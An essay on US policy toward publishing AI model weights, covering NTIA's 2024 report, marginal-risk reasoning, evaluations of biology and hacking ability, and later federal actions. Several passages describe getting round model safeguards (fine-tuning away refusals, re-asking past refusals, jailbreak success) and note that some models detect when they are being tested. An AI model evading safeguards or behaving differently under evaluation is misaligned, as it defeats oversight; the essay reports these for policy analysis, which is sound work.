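Publishing model weights was legal before NTIA began its inquiry, and the government could keep it legal by doing nothing. To restrict it, the government would have had to find the legal authority, decide which models to cover, and defend the decision against companies and universities, perhaps in court. NTIA's advice to leave publication alone for the time being therefore needs less explanation than advice to restrict it would have, which is the first reason to think the academic work changed little.

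### The federal position before February 2024

In June 2023, three months after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg as leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They complained that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before giving the model to researchers. They asked nine questions, including whether Meta had considered offering the model only through a service it controlled, and whether it had rules for when a model should stay private. They proposed no restriction and granted much of the case for openness, including the chance for outsiders to find and fix faults and the danger that a few firms would dominate AI.

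The senators compared LLaMA with a closed model, reporting that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They acknowledged that criminals had misused ChatGPT too, but thought that for now a company could control a centralised model more effectively. They wrote this three months before the workshop that led to Kapoor and Bommasani's paper, so people in Washington did not need the academics to suggest comparing open models with closed ones. But the senators did not ask whether a swindler needs a model to write such a note, which is the kind of baseline the academics later wanted.

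VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source* reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open AI developers. Three weeks before the letter, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley went further and published a legislative framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Such a body could have refused to let a developer publish its model's weights, although the framework was not aimed at open weights in particular.

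The White House took no side on open-weight models in President Biden's October 2023 order. Alan Davidson said in NTIA's announcement of the consultation that the models could "unleash innovation across communities" but that their accessibility "also poses serious risks". Neither he nor the President proposed restricting publication. Another agency, especially one concerned with weapons or intelligence, may have wanted limits, and officials often argue for them in private.

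The executive branch thus appears to have been undecided in early 2024. If it had publicly planned a ban, the July report would have been a reversal that needed a cause. Officials' public tone had softened by July, but no public plan changed.

### What NTIA was already asking

A week before the date on Kapoor and Bommasani's paper, NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and sources of information. In the Federal Register text, it also asked about benefits "as compared to fully closed models", a comparison that the academic framework has no step for. NTIA asked, too, whether anyone could regain control of published weights and whether training compute would remain a useful measure of risk. In much of the reasoning in its July report, NTIA answers questions it had asked in February.

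The agency had also set out much of the case for openness in the background to its questions, which gave three paragraphs to the benefits of open models and one to their risks. It wrote that limiting access to a few organisations could hold back innovation, and that open models could help people resist authoritarian regimes. It cited Seger and colleagues, who had written the fullest case for restricting the most capable open models, to support the claim that open models could spread the benefits of AI.

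The December 2023 brief by Bommasani and colleagues, which NTIA's staff already had, may have prompted the agency's comparative questions. This explanation is weak for the comparison with closed models, because the senators had made that comparison six months before the brief and anyone asked about open weights would probably make it. The explanation is stronger for the comparison with other sources of information, which is less obvious.

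But NTIA's staff could also have found that comparison elsewhere and written the question without the brief. RAND's study of biological attacks, which used the internet alone as its baseline, came out on 25 January 2024, and NTIA later cited it in at least four endnotes. The President's definition also implies a baseline, because it covers models that substantially lower the barrier to making weapons, and judging that requires knowing how high the barrier was before.

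### An agency used to open technology

President Biden gave the task to NTIA, which describes part of its work as keeping the internet "an engine for continued innovation and economic growth". NTIA's staff observed that the US government had tended towards a laissez-faire approach to new technologies. As an example, they quoted the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce: "governments should encourage industry self-regulation wherever appropriate". Officials from that tradition would want strong reasons before recommending controls on what people may put online. If Biden had asked the Commerce Department's export-control officials to write the report, they might have given more weight to security.

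NTIA's history helps explain why it opposed restrictions, but not why it wanted audits, thresholds and prepared responses. The staff discussed laissez-faire as one form of their third policy option, which they did not choose. They also recalled that early supporters of the World Wide Web expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it could make people lonely.

### Competition, and the companies that stood to gain

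The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was also coming out in favour of open weights. Its technology staff published a post about them on 10 July 2024, and 20 days later NTIA quoted its comments on the value that open-source software had brought. Jung pointed out in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting* that the post covered risks as well as benefits. On 25 July the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that open-weight models could "liberate startups from the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024). The benefits she listed included more innovation, more choice and lower costs for new firms (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*).

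The post appeared too late to have shaped much of NTIA's thinking, but it shows that officials at another agency saw value in open weights for reasons unrelated to marginal risk. The competition argument also appealed to both parties. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) reports that President Trump's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, made it too. The argument is less convincing as an explanation of NTIA's advice, because NTIA expected open weights to do little for competition among the companies that train the largest models.

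Several companies had money at stake. Blumenthal and Hawley noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, whose best models were closed, but also offered Meta's open model to its cloud customers. In an endnote, NTIA quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that a choice of models would help the company remain the leading cloud platform for AI. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it needs developers to publish them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA that open models keep AI from belonging only to "gatekeeper companies", and that relying on a few closed models creates "systemic risk".

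These companies got the main thing they wanted, but NTIA did not simply accept their account of themselves. It wrote that a company might publish a model to get its technology adopted first, push out competitors and benefit from the unpaid work of outside developers. It quoted a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union and others that large developers might abandon openness once they had gained enough from it. It also recommended audits, including compulsory ones if appropriate. An agency merely doing the industry's bidding would probably have left these things out.

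Lobbying and scholarship are also hard to separate, since Meta and Microsoft both asked NTIA to assess marginal risk. Without the paper, they would have lost a useful argument but kept many others. In August 2026, a letter on Microsoft's website argued for open weights on the grounds of American leadership, competition and customers' control over their technology (Microsoft, 2026).

### China

Rivalry with China gave officials reasons both to restrict open weights and to leave them alone. In favor of openness, NTIA thought that developing countries with access to American models might use models from hostile states less, "if at all", and that widespread use of American models would help the United States influence how the rest of the world used AI.

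The evidence on the other side was at least as concrete. NTIA noted that leading laboratories in rival countries had already used Llama 2's design to build models with similar abilities. Open models are cheap and can run where network connections are poor, which makes them suitable for military use. The agency also thought that countries with stricter rules might find it easier to set international standards, because other governments would copy existing regulations.

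In 2024 American open models were ahead of most foreign ones, so withholding them could plausibly have slowed a rival. The strategic case for openness is stronger when China publishes models of similar quality, because restricting American models then mostly sends users to Chinese developers. NTIA's staff mentioned the danger of losing users abroad but did not treat it as decisive. Competition with China may have made them more reluctant to restrict weights, but it could equally have supported the controls Withers suggested.

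### Whether a restriction would have worked

NTIA warned that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing similar weights, and developers abroad were already doing so. Mistral AI is French, and Stability AI told NTIA that Falcon-180B, an open model from an institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, had surpassed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 within about ten months. To keep foreign weights out, a government would have to block the websites that host them. NTIA feared that the internet would split into separate parts if some countries did this.

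Falling costs make enforcement harder still. NTIA cited Mosaic's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. By that rule, if a model costs $64 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost $1 million in three years. A government can watch the few companies able to spend $64 million on a model much more easily than everyone able to spend $1 million.

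These doubts apply less to the newest models. Few companies could afford to train one, and many of those were American, so a US rule could have delayed publication. A delay might have been useful if it gave the government time to prepare. NTIA accordingly wrote that the success of restrictions would depend in large part on agreement with other countries, and did not call them futile. That dependence is a reason to negotiate before restricting, whatever the marginal risk turns out to be.

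### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and some courts have extended that protection to computer source code. The Abundance Institute (2024), a non-profit that promotes new technologies, argued that weights also communicate information, to the computer that runs the model, and that people who publish them therefore have "a protected speech interest". NTIA referred readers to eight pages on the subject in the Center for Democracy & Technology's comment (2024). Another commenter, the legal scholar G.S. Hans, expected that companies might rely on *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a mathematician challenged export controls on encryption software.

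The law was unsettled, but NTIA thought a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression.

Even an uncertain legal threat can affect what officials recommend. If a court treated weights as protected speech, the government would probably have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it. That would be hard if people could do the same harm with a closed model or a library book. A government lawyer could arrive at something close to marginal risk from past court cases, without reading any AI research. This may be the best rival explanation for why NTIA insisted on evidence. But NTIA discussed the First Amendment only briefly and did not give this as its reason for wanting evidence.

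### The outcomes that did not happen

None of these forces was clearly enough by itself to produce NTIA's advice, but together they made a broad restriction unlikely, even without the academic work. That work could still have made some alternatives less likely than others.

| Possible advice | What it would have needed | Likely effect of the marginal-risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for publishing weights | A new law or a broad reading of existing ones, and an agency to issue the licences | Less likely, because supporters would have to show that publication adds danger |
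| A ban above a threshold of computing power | A number, and a reason to think that computing power tracks danger | Less likely, because a large model may add little to what people can already do |
| Limits on one class of model, such as biological design tools | Evidence about a particular danger, and possibly only existing export law | Depends on how much evidence officials demand |
| Promotion without conditions | Confidence that open weights add little risk now or later | Less likely, because the research found considerable added risk from image models |

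Licensing and a ban faced other obstacles. NTIA could not create a licensing system, and Congress had not created one. A ban could have used the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations from the President's reporting rule, but that would not have covered Llama 3.1 405B, the large open model Meta released a week before NTIA's report. Meta reported that training it took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A ban that covered the models available at the time would have needed a lower threshold and a reason for choosing it, and NTIA doubted that any single number would remain useful for long.

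The academic work could have made NTIA much less likely to recommend a broad restriction and still have had little chance of changing the decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such a recommendation was 10% without the work and 5% with it. The work would have halved the chance of a restriction, but there would be only a 5% chance that it had changed what NTIA recommended.

A more realistic alternative was for NTIA to recommend narrow, immediate limits on some of the biological models for which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted export rules prepared. NTIA would have lacked good evidence for these limits, since the center knew of no published study that measured how much biological design tools add to the danger. An official persuaded by the marginal-risk argument would probably wait for such a study, while a more cautious one might restrict the models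 first. If the academic work changed any recommendation, it most likely did so here, by raising the amount of evidence NTIA wanted before acting against a particular kind of model.

The research may also have kept NTIA from endorsing openness more fully. In *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (New America's Open Technology Institute, 2024), Prem Trivedi praised the report for recognising the value of open models to public safety, US interests abroad, competition, innovation and research. But NTIA also found that open weights were part of the problem with sexual images, relying on Kapoor and Bommasani's comparison with closed models and older technology. Without their paper, the agency would have had a weaker basis for this finding, and its report might have been slightly more favourable to openness on this point.

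### The records that would settle it

NTIA's drafts would be the most useful evidence, particularly any from before 27 March 2024, when the comment period closed and the 21 researchers sent their letter. If NTIA had already recommended monitoring without restrictions in such a draft, the letter cannot have caused that conclusion, though the earlier brief or paper might have. If NTIA had proposed licences or a ban, and dropped the proposal after its staff read the letter, that would be strong evidence of influence, especially if someone had noted the reason on the draft.

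Comments from other agencies could be just as revealing. The President had told the Commerce Department to consult the Secretary of State, and other departments probably saw the report before he did. If a security agency asked for restrictions and NTIA refused because nobody had shown a marginal risk, a real dispute would have been settled on marginal risk. If NTIA instead answered with arguments about China or the Constitution, the staff would seem to have used marginal risk mainly to present a decision they had reached on other grounds.

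Meeting logs would show who spoke to the staff before they finished the request for comment, and how often companies visited compared with academics. They could also show whether any of the paper's co-authors had early access besides Stefano Maffulli, whose organisation attended the February listening session, though such logs rarely record what persuaded anyone.

The remaining option is to interview Davidson, Travis Hall, Bertram Lee and the officials who reviewed their work. An interviewer should ask when they ruled out restrictions, and why, before mentioning the academics, because people easily adopt an explanation suggested to them. The interviewer should also check their memories against emails from the time. Anyone can request NTIA's papers under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold drafts and internal advice. The Biden White House's records become open to such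 requests in January 2030.

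## What later evidence shows about the risk open weights add

Since 2024, researchers have learned a lot about what open-weight models can do, but much less about how much harm publishing the weights adds. The models have become far better at hacking and at answering questions about dangerous biology, so the absolute risk, meaning the total risk from all sources, has probably grown. The marginal risk may not have grown. If open and closed models improve together, publishing the open ones may add no more risk than before.

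### The RAND exercise

NTIA, like Kapoor and Bommasani, cited a study by the research organisation RAND when it doubted that language models helped people plan biological attacks. In that study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

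Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological score *b* and the operational score *o* as √(*b* × *o*), which penalises a plan that scores badly on either. Scores of 9 and 1 give 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

| What the teams had | Teams | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
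|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and all of these were well above that.

With so few teams, though, the study could have missed a real effect. The 12 scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so a model could have moderately helped or moderately hurt. Individual teams scored from 1.98 to 5.11, and Mouton and colleagues thought a team's make-up probably mattered much more than access to a model.

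They also ran three extra teams, all with a model. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. Nobody can tell whether the models helped them, because there was no similar team without one. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting round safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all, but the researchers put this down mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Its plan also didn't go through the group review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

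RAND compared language models with the internet, not open models with closed ones. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. Someone with a model's weights can remove such refusals, so RAND's results partly reflect a safeguard that would not hold if the weights were released. But model B answered more readily, and its teams scored lower.

No plan was good enough to use, and the exercise did not cover laboratory work, which would probably have been harder. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the abilities of the models available in summer 2023. They did not measure how far the models fell short, and they recommended monitoring later ones. In 2024, the study was reasonable support for the claim that nobody had shown an added risk, but it can't support the same claim about the models of 2026.

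### OpenAI's test before a release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to estimate how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the larger of the two models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model would extend what people could already do in biology and hacking, and how capable it could become with further training.

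They trained a private copy to stop refusing requests and then to perform as well as possible in each field. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They then compared the trained copy with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

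The researchers ran the company's own biology tests on a version of o3 that did not refuse, because they assumed attackers could get round the safeguards on the public version. This assumption makes the marginal risk of an open release smaller, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 would-be fraudsters.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored below it on the others. It generally beat the other open models on these tests, but often only slightly. On biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It scored below o3 on every hacking test. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the most capable models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision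 to publish.

This is the clearest case of a developer applying a marginal-risk test before release. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025, and gpt-oss was the only one whose developer reported testing what people could do by altering the weights.

OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and its results could be off in either direction. It did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what they could already do. But a determined attacker might find better training material than OpenAI did, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

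Even if open weights add little risk to a high baseline, the total risk can still be high. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on one test of practical biological knowledge. The models still did much worse than experts on tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk because they feared that a series of small increases would add up to a dangerous level of risk.

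### How far open models trail closed ones

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the International AI Safety Report that the most capable open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used other organisations' data to estimate a gap of four to eight months.

In July 2026 AISI published its own measurements of the time gap between open and closed models with similar hacking ability. It gave models 70 short tasks, some suitable for a beginner and some for a specialist with ten years' experience, and also had them attack simulated computer networks. It then matched each open model with a closed one that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a similar comparison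 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who measured | Ability | Open models compared | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 4 |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 |

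The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who pays less per attempt can make more attempts, so an open model can add risk even if it is no more capable than a closed one.

NTIA planned to use closed models as an early warning. If officials needed 12 months to act, as in the earlier example, a delay of four to seven months would make a restriction five to eight months too late.

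The gap in months between open and closed models does not show how much their abilities differ. AISI did not predict whether future open models would match the jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When CAISI tested models on turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, while GLM-5.2, an open model only a few months behind an older closed model, scored 21%.

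These figures show when people can download abilities that a closed model already had, but they don't measure marginal risk. That risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards worked in the meantime, and on whether anyone fixed the weaknesses that the model could exploit.

### Biology

NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model then available gave more help with weapons tasks than the internet did, but nobody can safely say that of current models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models during 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as having reached the company's "High" level for biology, which it defines as giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

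These decisions show that developers thought the absolute risk had grown. If the new safeguards work, they also raise the marginal risk of later open models, because attackers get less help from closed models.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct. The result shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards, but does not show that a person with GLM-5.2 could do more than a person with a search engine. Testing that would require a trial that gives the model to some people and not to others, like RAND's exercise but with current models and more people.

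Developers may be able to reduce the risk by removing dangerous material from the training data. Some researchers have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, according to Casper and colleagues, and such models have proved harder to retrain for misuse. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data for gpt-oss but saw no substantial effect. Even a model that has never learned the material may answer correctly if a user gives it the relevant textbook.

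### Finding and exploiting software flaws

When Kapoor and Bommasani rated the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection as low in early 2024, they assumed that defenders would keep their advantage.

The absolute risk has risen since then. In OpenAI's tests of August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break through any of five simulated networks without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded from their joint test that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. Moonshot planned to publish the weights later that month, and by September *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026)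 listed Kimi K3 among the capable open-weight models.

A success rate of one in ten can still be dangerous because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Trying repeatedly is easier on a private copy of some software than on a live network, where the attacker has to stay unnoticed. The simulation was also easier than most real targets, because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it.

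The marginal risk depends on the baseline:

- Compared with web search, Kimi K3 adds a lot. A search engine can help someone learn to attack a network but cannot carry out the attack.
- Compared with the open weights already available, it adds something measurable. On average it reached step 17 of the simulated attack, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had come out about a month earlier. On the test of turning flaws into attacks it scored 32% against 24%.
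- Compared with the best closed models, it adds nothing in skill. They reached step 28.5 on average, and they achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The testers had turned off some safeguards on the closed models to measure the models' full ability, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards may therefore gain more from the weaker open model. However, Bengio and colleagues say that attempts to get round safeguards still succeed at a high rate, so attackers can misuse closed models too.

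The open models' safeguards did little even before anyone tampered with them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an attack. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Reports also disagree about how close open models are to closed ones, partly because they test different skills. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as one of Anthropic's most restricted models at finding particular kinds of flaw. CAISI found a much wider gap in exploiting flaws that had already been found. Kapoor and Bommasani's low rating was for finding flaws, where open models seem to be closer to the best closed ones. Finding flaws also helps people who want to fix them.

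Defenders still get some of the best tools first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, add that selected security firms could test the model before others had access. Two weeks is enough to fix some software, but many organisations take longer to install the fixes.

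Evidence of actual attacks is harder to interpret. AI companies report that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyber operations. But a company can monitor misuse only on its own service, so these reports probably undercount what people do with downloaded models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models trained for malicious tasks and thousands of text models whose users had trained away the safeguards. This research shows that people make such models, but not how many crimes they commit with them or whether they would otherwise have used other tools.

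The low rating therefore no longer holds. Defenders still get access earlier than attackers, but their lead has shrunk to months or weeks, and the models have improved far more than was assumed in the 2024 assessment. The marginal risk is clearly higher relative to ordinary web search, but uncertain relative to closed models, because nobody has measured how many attackers their safeguards stop.

### Sexual images

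Kapoor and Bommasani rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Later evidence gives no reason to lower that rating. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The original assessment covered images of adults, but offenders in both categories rely on the same properties of open models.

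Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI to make intimate images without consent as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe such misuse is remain limited. Open models are popular among offenders, but this does not show how many images offenders would have made without those models.

The absolute risk can stay high while a new release adds little, since people already have image models they can use for this abuse. A new model could add more if it made the abuse much easier or produced convincing video. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of several image and video models commonly used for deepfakes. Only the developers of FLUX and Wan mentioned filtering the training data for safety, and no developer reported testing whether users could undo the model's safeguards. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but outsiders can't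 rely on those.

### Why marginal risk is still hard to measure

Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models would pose compared with closed ones. Their paper appeared in a journal in March 2026 and as a preprint in August, but its survey of developers dates from October 2025. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. They cited the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 for this, so it is not a new finding about evaluations done in 2026.

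Testing has improved since then. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both open and closed models, and the British and American institutes now regularly measure open models against closed ones. But these comparisons cover only abilities, while the framework also covers attackers and defences. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability before release.

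Tse and colleagues suggest scaling the testing effort to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This would save small developers considerable work. But if closed models improve quickly, an open model could be well below them and still be more dangerous than anything available a year before. Tse and colleagues therefore also want fixed limits beyond which a developer should not release a model, however it compares with others.

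A fuller measurement would give the same task to four groups of people. The first would have only web search, the second a closed model with its safeguards on, the third an older open-weight model, and the fourth the new open-weight model with its safeguards removed. RAND studied people, but its only baseline was the internet, while OpenAI used several baselines but tested its models without human participants.

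Such a trial would be expensive. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%, as in the earlier example. RAND's 12 main teams had 36 members in total. If the trial ran for seven weeks, as RAND's did, and researchers also needed time to recruit people and score their work, developers might well publish a better model before the results were ready.

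## What became of the federal position after 2024

In December 2026 anyone in the United States could still legally publish model weights, as NTIA had recommended, but federal officials had largely stopped giving NTIA's reasons for allowing it. Only one later decision openly relied on the agency's report, an export rule that the next administration withdrew before companies had to comply. From 2025 officials mostly defended open weights as a way to help American businesses and compete with China, and they carried out only parts of the monitoring plan.

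### The export rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, acted first. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which took effect a week before President Biden left office, required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bureau would normally refuse a licence, except for exports to 18 allies and partners such as Japan and Germany. The rule restricted only where the weights could be sent, so customers abroad could still use the models over the internet.

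The bureau did not restrict open weights, for three reasons. It knew of no open model trained with that much computation. It judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. And it had determined that "for now" the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks. The beneficiaries it described were independent safety researchers, small companies such as makers of translation software, and governments that wanted to examine the models.

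These reasons could stop applying once an open model crossed the threshold. The bureau expected models above that level to make it significantly easier to threaten national security, so such a release would have reopened the question.

The bureau cited NTIA's report twice. The first citation follows a statement that the bureau would not require licences for open weights, "consistent with its general practice". Export law already exempted published technology, so the bureau could have reached this decision without NTIA. The second citation is better evidence of influence. In its official explanation of the regulation, the bureau referred to the report and repeated its advice, writing that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do "if heightened risks emerge".

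The bureau had also worked with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with the intelligence agencies, and it presented the decision on open weights as a joint one. These agencies were the most likely in government to want restrictions on open weights. They may have argued for some in private, but they accepted a rule that included none.

The bureau's explanation of the controls on weights does not use the phrase "marginal risk". The bureau weighed the benefits of open models against their risks, without separating out the risk they added. However, a neighbouring provision used the best open model as a baseline. Closed models weaker than that one needed no licence, because anyone who wanted to misuse them could download a better model and would have no reason to steal the weights.

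A company needed a licence to export a closed model only if training it took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least as many as would be needed to train a model as capable as the best open one. For example, if the best open model was as capable as one trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> without a licence, even though it was over the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

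This is sound marginal reasoning, but it meant that every better open release would have loosened the controls on closed models. Oddly, the rule also let a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one data centre in a restricted country publish them to the whole world.

### Two withdrawals

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 five days after the Federal Register printed the export rule. His administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* later said the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". NTIA's advice had never been legally binding, but the revocation ended the order's reporting duties for developers of the largest models. Their reports would have been an obvious source of early warning for NTIA's plan. Officials could still monitor the risks, but without the backing of a presidential order.

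The Bureau of Industry and Security next announced that it was rescinding the export rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), dated 13 May, it said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". The announcement mentions neither open weights nor NTIA's report. Companies had been due to comply from 15 May, so the rule's exemption for open weights never took practical effect.

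The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule. When the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote about the change, the bureau had not yet published the notice of repeal, so the provisions were technically still in force. On the day of the announcement, the bureau also warned the public about the possible consequences of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. The new administration dropped the controls on weights but remained interested in controlling chips, as its predecessor had been.

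### A law against publishing images

Congress acted against the publication of intimate images without the subject's consent, the harm for which the evidence against open models was strongest. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images, including realistic fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and had a year to set up a procedure for these requests.

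This is a downstream measure of the kind that Kapoor and Bommasani, and later NTIA, favoured. It applies to people who post images and the platforms that host them, whatever software produced the images, and places no duty on developers of image models.

The resemblance is poor evidence of influence, though. The act mentions neither marginal risk nor NTIA's report. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, a month before NTIA published its report. It also covers genuine photographs, which people were misusing long before open image models existed. And it omits a measure the researchers thought warranted, action against versions of models that people make specifically to produce these images.

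### From monitoring to promotion

The administration set out its own position on open weights in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, writing that open models have "unique value for innovation" and listing familiar benefits to start-ups, academics and organisations with sensitive data. It added that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research, so America needed leading open models "founded on American values".

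The decision whether to publish was "fundamentally up to the developer". For the government's part, the plan recommends five actions:

- Create a better financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics do not have to sign long contracts to get it.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models and data through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource.
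- Prepare that resource to operate permanently.
- Publish a new national strategy for AI research.
- Have NTIA bring companies and others together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these actions concerns the risks of publication, and the plan's section on open weights does not mention marginal risk or the 2024 report. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* pointed out that NTIA had run the public consultation on open weights under Biden. The agency had gone from weighing the risks and benefits of open models to encouraging businesses to use them.

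The administration came close in the Action Plan to the policy of promoting openness that NTIA had considered in 2024 but not adopted. Several of the benefits it listed, such as the value of weights for research, also appear in Kapoor and Bommasani's paper, but by 2025 those points were common. The researchers' work was distinctive for how it assessed risk, and the administration did not use that method here.

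Elsewhere, the plan does support testing. It recommends developing better methods for evaluating models and gives much of the work to CAISI, which the Commerce Department had created the month before by renaming the AI Safety Institute.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

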